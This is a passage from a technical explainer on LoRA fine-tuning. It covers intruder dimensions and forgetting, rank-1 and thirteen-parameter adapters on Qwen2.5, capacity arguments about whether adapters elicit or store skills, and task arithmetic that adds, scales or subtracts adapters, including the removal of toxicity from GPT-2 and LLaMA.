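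A singular vector of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular.) A vector can meet this condition even though the original singular vectors together span the whole space, because the space has so many dimensions. In two dimensions, any vector has a cosine of at least 0.71, ignoring sign, with one of two perpendicular axes. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can make the same angle with every axis, and its cosine with each is then only 1/64.

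Shuttleworth and colleagues compare each of the ten strongest write directions of a tuned matrix with all the write directions of the original. They count a direction as an intruder if its similarity to the closest match falls below the threshold, then total the intruders across all matrices. The pattern held over a wide range of thresholds and when they examined more than ten directions.

In Llama 2, adapters of rank 256 and below had intruders, while a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently at rank 16 and below and were rare or absent at rank 64. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had one among their ten strongest directions, but further down the list, full fine-tuning on code produced about as many as LoRA did. *VeFA* (2025), a paper by other researchers that proposes a rival to LoRA, also reports intruders in RoBERTa-Large on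 several GLUE tasks. On the two tasks it examined in detail, however, most of the update lay within the column space of the pretrained matrix.

Whether intruders appear also depends on $\alpha$. The results above use the common setting $\alpha = 2r$. When Shuttleworth and colleagues instead fixed $\alpha$ at 8, RoBERTa adapters of every rank had intruders, and the models forgot more. The high-rank adapters also used little of their capacity, as measured by *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions an update uses. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, while one dominant direction and nine negligible ones give a value close to 1. With $\alpha = 8$, a rank-768 adapter had an effective rank below 50, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning.

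### Where the intruders come from

The first training step already separates the two methods. Let $G$ be the gradient for a weight matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the first updates are

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A_0^{\top} A_0$$

where $A_0$ is the adapter's random starting matrix. Multiplying by $A_0^{\top}A_0$ keeps only the part of the gradient that reads along the adapter's $r$ starting directions. As training goes on, the changes pile up in a small number of directions, and one of these can become strong enough to rank among the matrix's largest.

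The product form probably makes this worse. If $A$ and $B$ each amplify one direction four times as much as another, and their directions line up, their product amplifies the first direction sixteen times as much as the second. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze $A$ with all its singular values equal and trained only $B$, the number of high-ranking intruders fell sharply.

They also describe how to make an intruder without training, by adding a random rank-1 matrix whose strength exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) extends this into a formula for the update strength at which an intruder should appear in each layer, and tests it on models with seven to eight billion parameters. The formula uses only the singular values and vectors of the pretrained weights, with no information about the task. If it holds up, an investigator who finds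 an intruder can infer that the update was strong relative to the original matrix, but little about what the model learned.

### Shrinking the largest intruder

To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and changed its size:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ is the intruder's piece of the tuned matrix. Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ removes the piece. For Llama 2, the measure of the new skill was test accuracy on GSM8K or HumanEval. The measure of forgetting was how much fine-tuning had raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) on text like that used in pretraining.

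| Training set | Rank | Change in accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.7 | Change in accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting removed, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 16 | −2.7% | 28.2% | −15.0% | 46.5% |
| MetaMath | 64 | +0.3% | 14.2% | −5.8% | 29.1% |
| MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | 15.5% | −0.1% | 33.3% |
| Magicoder (code) | 16 | −0.1% | 13.2% | −1.6% | 37.5% |
| Magicoder | 64 | +0.3% | 4.3% | −5.0% | 12.7% |
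| Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | 7.0% | −4.3% | 12.8% |

In the best case in the table, rank 256 on MetaMath, shrinking the intruders to three-tenths of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16 on the same data, the same shrinking lowered accuracy by 15%. The results were much more consistent with $\lambda = 0.7$. Forgetting always decreased, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.7%.

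The skill is harder to separate from the forgetting in smaller adapters. At rank 1, both have to share a single direction in each matrix. With rank-1 adapters on RoBERTa, shrinking the intruder dimensions to a tenth of their size lowered MNLI accuracy by 18.7% and removed only 13.3% of the forgetting. At rank 8, it lowered accuracy by 5.1% and removed 24.7% of the forgetting.

The two measurements may not be equally sensitive. Accuracy changes only when the model's final answer changes, whereas loss responds to every small shift in probability, so moderately weakening almost any component might affect the loss first. A control by Shuttleworth and colleagues partly addresses this concern. In RoBERTa, they also shrank a neighbouring pretrained singular vector of similar strength. Forgetting increased, and accuracy fell more sharply than when they shrank the intruder. So weakening a strong direction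 doesn't always improve the loss.

But the neighbouring vector belongs to the base model, where one would expect any change to do harm. A comparison with another part of the adapter would be more informative. If shrinking a non-intruding part of the same strength reduced forgetting as much, with the same loss of accuracy, the intruders would have no special role.

Even with this gap, the experiment shows that the size of a component in an adapter is a poor guide to how much a skill depends on it. Someone looking for the mathematical skill in the rank-256 adapter might well start with the strongest new direction in each matrix, but most of that direction's strength was unnecessary for the mathematics. The direction itself may still have been needed, because nearly a third of it remained at $\lambda = 0.3$.

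### Intruders and forgetting across training runs

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates and counted intruders during training. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.971, where 1 means they always rise together. For the Llama 2 models, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with test accuracy in either case.

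The figure of 0.971 comes from one task and one small model, in runs that differed mainly in learning rate and length of training. A higher learning rate makes larger changes of every kind, so it would tend to increase both intruders and forgetting even if neither caused the other. The evidence for a causal link therefore has to come from the shrinking experiment. The runs do show that LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning, because the adapters forgot more at the highest learning rates.

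Spreading an update over more directions might reduce forgetting. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) starts from the view that forgetting depends on both the size of an update and how it is distributed. It trains adapters to have a higher effective rank within a fixed limit on their strength. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that effective rank wasn't enough to explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

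### Six tasks in a row

An adapter that forgets less after one task can do worse after several. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence: MNLI, QQP, sentiment, two tests of common sense, and fact verification. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained that task's classifier, so a low score couldn't come just from a mismatch between the classifier and the changed activations. When Houlsby and colleagues removed modules from BERT, a low score could have come from such a mismatch alone.

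The two methods initially performed equally well on MNLI. As the models were trained on more tasks, adapters of every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated in the merged weights. Full fine-tuning kept the original singular vectors largely intact. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that it is safer to keep a separate adapter for each task than to merge them sequentially.

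Merging adapters in sequence also makes it harder to remove just one. An engineer who has kept all six files can subtract them all and recover the base model. Each round of training froze the weights it started from, but after the first round those weights already included the earlier updates. Subtracting only the first adapter therefore removes its update exactly, but leaves the other five in a model they weren't trained for.

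### How far the weights move

An adapter can also differ from full fine-tuning in how much it changes the weights overall. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning on mathematics, a LoRA run moved the weights about seven times less than a full fine-tuning run. But the LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with base weights stored in four bits each and stopped at step 100, while the full run used a 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and continued to step 200. Model size, precision and length of training could each have affected the ratio, so it doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

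The units of the absolute figures are unclear. Verma gives the overall changes as 0.000145% and 0.001010% of the size of the weights, but gives the changes for the MLPs alone as 0.000146 and 0.001063, with no percent sign. The two sets are consistent only if the overall figures are also fractions. On that reading, full fine-tuning changed the weights by about a tenth of one percent. Either way, the larger overall change is about seven times the smaller.

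Verma calls these updates diffuse because no weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. Diffuseness in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish LoRA from the other method. It also doesn't indicate an update's rank, because even a rank-1 update can shift every entry of a matrix slightly.

Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of full updates during Llama 2's continued pretraining on code. For one query matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it took about 2,000 directions to account for 90% of the variation in the update. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the updates had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding faint random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of singular values, so the count may include many directions that do nothing for the task. They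 also note that a high-rank result doesn't rule out a solution that needs only a few directions, and that instruction tuning might produce lower ranks.

Verma also found a loss of ability, this time in models of the same size. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.458 before fine-tuning when it reasoned at length before answering. It scored 0.222 after full fine-tuning and 0.467 with LoRA. Here too the full run had twice as many steps and used higher precision, which Verma partly acknowledges by calling the comparison imperfectly controlled. Verma attributes the loss to the input-embedding and output layers, which full fine-tuning changed and the adapter left alone. A simple test of this claim about location would be to restore those two layers to their original values and see whether the AIME score recovers.

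### What an adapter can reveal about a fully fine-tuned model

A successful adapter proves that a low-rank change is enough for the task, so even a model trained without an adapter didn't need thousands of independent changes to each matrix. But full fine-tuning may have found a different solution. The GPT-3 subspace study compared adapters only with other adapters, so the directions the adapters shared may partly reflect the training method.

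Adapters and full fine-tuning seem to resemble each other more in behaviour than in weights. In Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning runs, the two improved at nearly the same pace, and models trained either way began to backtrack and check their own work. But their behaviour can still differ in detail. He and colleagues cite a comparison of instruction-tuned models in which LoRA changed next-word probabilities less, and mainly in places such as the beginnings of sentences, while full fine-tuning followed the training data more closely.

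Side effects are the riskiest thing to infer from an adapter. An investigator who trains a small adapter to study why fine-tuning damages other abilities may end up studying intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning mostly doesn't produce. The finding could then change with $\alpha$ or the learning rate, even if the training data stayed the same.

One way to check is to test the adapter's directions in the fully fine-tuned model. For one weight matrix, let the columns of $U$ be the adapter's write directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The part of the full update that writes along them is $UU^{\top}\Delta W_{\text{full}}$. An experimenter can keep only this part in every matrix and see whether the skill remains, or delete it and see whether the skill disappears. If the skill remains after the deletion, the fully fine-tuned model has at least one way of performing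 the task that differs from the adapter's.

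## Qwen2.5: reasoning gains from rank-1 adapters and from thirteen numbers

When a low-rank adapter matches full fine-tuning, it may have stored a new skill or elicited one that the base model already had. Two experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, bear on this question because they make the adapter very small. In one, researchers trained a rank-1 adapter and tried to work out what each of its directions responds to. In the other, a different team trained only thirteen parameters, which is too few to store much.

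### A rank-1 adapter trained on 1,000 reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Fully fine-tuning a model to do this changes billions of weights slightly, which makes the result hard to study. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, instead trained a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and studied the adapter. They trained it on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, for a total of roughly ten million tokens. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model.

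They tested it on AIME 2024, on a broader set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column divides the adapter's gain by the gain from full fine-tuning. This share is imprecise for AIME, which has only 30 problems. The adapter solved eight more than the base model and full fine-tuning solved eleven more, so one more problem solved by the adapter would raise the share by nine percentage points. Still, the adapter clearly passes the sufficiency test on all three exams.

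### What the 448 numbers respond to

The model has 64 layers, each with three MLP matrices and four attention matrices, so the adapter has 192 MLP components and 256 attention components. At each token, each rank-1 component computes one number, the dot product $a \cdot x$ of its read vector $a$ and its input $x$. These 448 numbers are all that the adapter takes from the model's activations at that token.

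At higher ranks the corresponding numbers have no fixed meaning, but at rank 1 the only way to change the two vectors without changing the adapter's update is to multiply $a$ by a non-zero number and divide the write vector by the same number. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains that this determines both directions except for their scale and sign.

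To label the components, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages of training text that activated each one most strongly and asked another language model what the passages had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. For comparison, they labelled MLP neurons (single entries in the list of numbers inside an MLP) from the unadapted model in the same way. The adapter's components responded more often than the neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases that organise a chain of reasoning.

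The labelling model rated only 22% of the components as cleanly responding to a single thing, about the same rate as for the neurons. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* argues that responding to several things is inherent to rank-1 adapters, since one direction has to carry everything that fine-tuning changes in its matrix.

Ward and colleagues got clearer labels by training a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. This network rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had about 2,000 usable patterns, and the labelling model rated 62% of them as clean. The patterns included "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, "is" used to mean "equals" in a definition, and the formula for the volume of a sphere. A pattern can combine components from many layers, so a clear label doesn't show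 that the concept is stored in any one matrix.

The labels also describe only when a component is active. A component that responds to "Wait" might lengthen the reasoning, cut it short or make no difference to the answer. Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often miss a feature's true role.

### Removing parts of the adapter

Ablation gives more direct evidence of what the components do. Ward and colleagues set one component at a time to zero and found that the model's next-token probabilities changed most when the component was in a middle or late layer, especially layer 44, 45, 46 or 62. Zeroing MLP components had more effect than zeroing attention components. The researchers then removed all components of one kind and repeated the exams.

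| Test | Base model | Whole adapter | Attention components removed | MLP components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The MLP components alone add more than the attention components alone on every test, but the two separate gains do not always add up to the whole adapter's gain. On MATH500 they do: the MLP components add 6.6 points and the attention components add 1.0, for a total of 7.6. On GPQA-Diamond the separate gains are 2.5 and 1.5 points, less than half of the whole adapter's 9.1 when combined. On AIME the MLP components alone add 13.3 points and the attention components alone lower the score by 10.0, while the whole adapter adds 26.7. Much of the improvement on these two harder tests therefore depends on having both kinds of component.

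The attention components were trained alongside the MLP components and may not work well without them, so the drop below the base model's AIME score doesn't show that the attention components are harmful in themselves. The drop is also only three problems.

These ablations also don't show that a reasoning adapter needs attention components. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the MLPs alone did as well as adapters on both the MLPs and the attention blocks. If Ward and colleagues had trained only MLP components from the start, those might have learned to do what the attention components do here.

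Ward and colleagues also hoped to show that individual directions from the adapter affect the output. They tried steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes, but the results were inconclusive. The pushes had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal magnitude, and at that strength the model became very prone to backtracking and writing "Wait".

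This may be a weak backtracking direction, but a push that large takes the model far outside its normal range, and perhaps any sufficiently large disturbance makes it double back. Pushing equally hard along random directions would help to tell these explanations apart. The adapter may also work through many small changes at once, with each direction doing little alone. For now, the evidence that the whole adapter improves reasoning is much stronger than the evidence about what any one direction contributes.

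### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

This adapter is also too large to show whether training stored the reasoning in it or elicited reasoning the base model could already do. It has somewhat under ten million parameters, so at the two bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites, it could hold nearly 20 million bits. Memorising its training set would take about ten million bits, at one bit per token. A much smaller adapter would make a better test.

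Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter with thirteen parameters. Ordinary LoRA cannot be that small, because even at rank 1 it needs a full-length read vector and a full-length write vector, which together have 8,192 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

The first reduction comes from Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, who fix both sets of directions before training. They take the SVD of the frozen matrix $W_0$, keep its $r$ largest pieces and use

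$$W = W_0 + U_r \Sigma_r R V_r^{\top}$$

where $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold the write and read directions of those pieces, and $\Sigma_r$ holds their singular values. Training changes only $R$, a matrix with $r$ rows and $r$ columns. At $r = 1$, $R$ is a single number $\rho$, and the adapter turns the matrix's strongest piece from $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$ into $(1+\rho)\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. It can make that piece stronger or weaker and can do nothing else. At $r = 2$, $R$ has four numbers. Two of them rescale the two strongest pieces, and the other two connect the read direction of one piece to the write direction of the other.

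Bałazy and colleagues argue for choosing the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights $W_0$. The best $r$ directions would be the strongest singular directions of the average fine-tuning gradient, but that gradient isn't known before fine-tuning. They therefore assume that fine-tuning gradients resemble those from the end of pretraining, and that $W_0$ is roughly proportional to the sum of those late pretraining gradients. On these assumptions, the strongest directions of $W_0$ are a good substitute.

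The assumption may often fail. Bałazy and colleagues report that random directions did about as well on a sentiment task. The adapters that Hu and colleagues trained on GPT-3 also worked along directions in which the frozen matrix was fairly weak. LoRA-XS can't use those weak directions, yet Bałazy and colleagues found that it matched or beat LoRA on their tests. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that an adapter can often do without the directions LoRA would have found.

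TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, makes two further reductions. It replaces the free matrix $R$ with

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

where each $P_i$ is a matrix of random numbers that stays fixed, and training changes only the $u$ coefficients. Suppose $r = 2$, $u = 1$ and the random matrix is

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -1.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If training sets $v_1 = 0.5$, then $R$ has entries 0.15, −0.55, 0.4 and 0.1. The adapter strengthens the matrix's largest piece by 15% and its second largest by 10%, and adds two cross-connections. Training can only scale these four changes together, in proportion.

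The last reduction comes from making several matrices share the same coefficients. A model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would need at least 560 numbers without sharing, but only one if all the matrices shared it. The thirteen numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct probably come from partial sharing, since the model has 196 such matrices and dividing them into groups of sixteen gives thirteen groups. Each number would then change up to sixteen matrices together. The method is a version of the random-subspace training that Li and colleagues used, with the random directions restricted to the strongest part of each matrix.

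### Two ways of training thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues trained these adapters on GSM8K's 7,500 problems in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to predict the tokens of worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer by whether its final result was correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored as follows on problems outside the training set.

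| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training thirteen numbers with reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 points. Supervised training of thirteen numbers raised it by seven, and Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

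The size of these gains depends on the 76% baseline. In another table in the paper, for models trained on harder problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with thirteen numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points. The 76.0% in that table is the starting score of the three-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from an earlier study and don't explain why the two baselines differ.

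A likely reason is that an untrained model's score depends on the prompt's instructions for giving the answer and on how the program extracts it. The smaller model's baseline varies too. It is 76.0% in the table but must be below 60% in another experiment, because the paper counts a score of 70% there as an improvement of more than ten points. If the untrained model often solved problems but didn't present the answers as required, part of the 15-point gain would come from learning the format, which is a fairly trivial kind of elicitation.

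Across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME, full fine-tuning raised the average score from 40.3 to 55.2. Training only thirteen numbers raised it to 50.1, about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 raised it to 53.2, or 87% of the gain. The share was much smaller on Minerva Math, where training thirteen numbers raised the score only from 25.7 to 27.1, while full fine-tuning raised it to 38.6.

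### What 208 bits can hold

Morris and colleagues stored each of the thirteen numbers in 16 bits, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is about enough for a five-word sentence. Storing even one bit about each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems would take 36 times as much space.

The base model, the random matrices and the sharing scheme are all fixed before training starts. Training sets only the thirteen numbers, so it selects one of at most $2^{208}$ models that these ingredients already define. Nobody has shown that all of these models resemble the base model. But a random matrix contains no arithmetic, so if one of these models can solve school mathematics problems, nearly everything it needs for that must come from the pretrained weights. The thirteen numbers cannot contain the skill, and at most they indicate how to reach it.

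This strongly supports elicitation over storage in this case. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change. In particular, it may learn to write longer answers, which other work has found to help in mathematics. In their training runs, models with larger adapters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer responses. That fits their theory, but it doesn't show that length caused the improvement. Prompting the untrained model to write at the same length would be a useful comparison.

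Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the capacity argument in a more general form. For a task $T$, a required score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it has access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or an adapter. No algorithm can find the minimum, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

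A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% beforehand. The shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts, those of medium length mostly contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. A prompt can therefore improve performance in some of the same ways as an adapter, and if a few hundred bytes of prompt can bring out an ability, that ability is not located in an adapter that also brings it out.

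The program length needed depends heavily on the starting model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further benefit. Morris and colleagues started from post-trained "Instruct" models for their main results. The thirteen-number result therefore doesn't show that pretraining alone brought Qwen to within 208 bits of its final score, since post-training may account for most of that progress.

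A small number of bits also limits how much a model can have overfitted to its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a bound on how far accuracy on new problems can fall below accuracy on the training problems. Its main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. With $C = 208$ and $m = 7{,}500$, this comes to about ten percentage points. The bound applies with high probability, and only if the new problems come from the same source as the old ones.

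Zhu, Alur and Kang also applied TinyLoRA beyond mathematics. They trained sixteen numbers for each of 249 matrices in Qwen3.5-4B, 3,984 in all, and rounded every number to one of five levels. The compressed updates were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long. They reached 84–97% of the accuracy of rank-64 adapters in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries.

### Limits of the capacity argument

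The capacity argument is about where the information came from, so it can't show whether the adapters draw out reasoning or memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5 met material from several popular mathematics tests, including MATH500 and AIME, during pretraining. If so, an adapter may partly be helping the model recall answers rather than reason. This would also affect two of the three exams in Ward and colleagues' experiment. It weakens the claim that the thirteen numbers elicit *reasoning*, but not the case for elicitation, since memorised answers are in the base model too. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement-learning comparisons because training data of this sort makes it hard to tell what a Qwen model learns later.

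Llama models responded less than Qwen models in Morris and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved on its baseline, and with about 500 it reached 85% on GSM8K. The team estimates that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama for the same performance. They also found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to get within 5% of their best score. Both results make sense if a tiny adapter can only bring out abilities the base model already has, since some models have more of them. The finding that thirteen numbers are enough is therefore a result about Qwen and mathematics, and other combinations of model and task will need their own experiments.

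The argument also doesn't extend to tasks that require new facts. The base model can't supply a random telephone number it has never encountered, so the adapter would have to store it. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, and six of them would nearly fill the adapter. Larger adapters have room for new knowledge, possibly including virology that a developer would want to keep in a removable module.

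*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that, with adapters of that size, a higher score alone doesn't show whether training taught the model something new or elicited an ability it already had. The paper proposes a measure of how much a model has absorbed, based on sending someone the training examples one at a time and compressing each with the model as trained so far. The excess description length is the total length of these messages minus what it would have been if the fully trained model had compressed them all. It estimates how much predictive information moved from the data into the parameters. The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on this quantity.

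The results of Zhu, Alur and Kang also raise doubts about whether adapters are specific to the field they were trained in. They tested adapters trained in one field on the other three. The mathematics adapter helped in all of them, and in general knowledge the accuracy their method guarantees was 25.9 points above the base model's score, so its update is not specific to mathematics. The update may encourage longer reasoning, or it may have taught the model to put its answer in a box, as the graders expected in both fields.

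### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that supervised training does so much worse at this size because it makes a small adapter use much of its capacity on irrelevant detail. A worked answer contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its wording and layout. Supervised training penalises the model for mispredicting these too, and nothing in the data marks them as irrelevant. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the rewards, which provide at most one bit per answer. Features that lead to correct answers consistently correlate with reward over many samples, while irrelevant features vary at random and tend to cancel out.

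The hypothesis is plausible, but a sparse signal can't be the whole explanation. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each produce up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what thirteen numbers can store. Reinforcement learning must therefore work here because the rewards repeatedly favor the same few changes.

Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to teach a model with a small adapter. The small adapter's model wrote its own answers, and the teacher provided a signal for every token. On mathematics, this method achieved rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did in the same number of steps. The result complicates the hypothesis, because on a simple reading a tiny adapter should be badly suited to a signal so much denser than a single reward per answer.

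In both successful methods, the model learns from text it wrote itself. In Morris and colleagues' supervised runs, it learned from answers that came from elsewhere, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might change the result. Supervised training on correct answers sampled from Qwen could test this. If training only thirteen numbers this way worked nearly as well as it does with reinforcement learning, the source of the text would matter more than the sparsity of the signal.

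### What deleting the thirteen numbers removes

Detaching a TinyLoRA adapter restores the base model, which already contains nearly everything needed for the skill. Anyone with the same random matrices can recover the higher score by re-entering the thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Someone without the matrices can train another thirteen numbers or try a better prompt. The original numbers combined with different random matrices would define a different model, which might not be any better at mathematics. A developer who deletes such an adapter to get rid of an ability removes a convenient way of using it, but the ability remains in the weights.

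## Scaling, subtracting and adding adapters

Deleting an adapter leaves the base model's abilities in place. Setting the adapter's strength $\lambda$ to −1 subtracts it, which might leave the model with less of the trained behaviour than the base model had. Values above 1 might strengthen the behaviour, and adding two adapters might give one model both of their skills. Researchers have made all of these work to some extent, but the results are harder to predict than one would expect from the arithmetic.

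### Task vectors

The arithmetic started with full fine-tuning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector, $\tau$. They then built new models with weights

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

and chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out examples. A LoRA file is a task vector too, stored as pairs of thin matrices.

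To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the researchers first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used a classifier to score the toxicity of 1,000 samples of each model's writing, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check fluency.

| Model | Toxic samples | Perplexity |
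|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction removed most of the toxicity that GPT-2 had before any fine-tuning. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

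Ilharco and colleagues also tried subtraction on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In the largest version, subtraction lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, so that drop may come from any change to the weights, not specifically from subtracting what the model learned for a task.

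### Negating one factor, adding two

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, brought this arithmetic to LoRA. Reversing an adapter takes some care, because flipping the sign of every number in the file does nothing:

$$(-B)(-A) = BA$$

They therefore flip only $B$ and leave $A$ alone.

They repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Large with an adapter. Adding the toxic adapter raised the share of toxic samples from 5.8% to 34.3%. Subtracting it instead lowered the share to 0.1% and raised perplexity only from 16.44 to 16.67. Subtracting a full fine-tuning update left 2.0% of samples toxic, with a perplexity of 16.94.

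Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adapter did better because it modifies far fewer parameters and so is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities. But $BA$ can still change every entry of the matrices it is attached to. The subtractions also differed in strength, with $\lambda = 1$ for the adapter and 0.5 for full fine-tuning.

They then tried a larger model, Meta's LLaMA, with Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that teaches it to follow instructions. They trained this adapter further on toxic instructions and responses, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change from the original adapter. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic responses fell from 20% to 6%. GPT-4's average rating for helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 7.87 to 7.63. These scores come from a single setting, so they don't test how robust the removal of toxic behavior is.

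Addition has a similar trap. The obvious way to add two LoRA files is to add the matching matrices, but multiplying out the result gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. Suppose the furniture shop has one adapter for French and another for sofas. With the cross terms, inputs that should only trigger French also trigger some sofa recommendations, and inputs that should only trigger sofa recommendations also trigger some French. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the factors of two adapters has the same problem. With equal weights, each adapter's own update is reduced to a quarter of its strength, and the cross terms make up the rest. Averaging the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ instead keeps each update at half strength and produces no cross terms.

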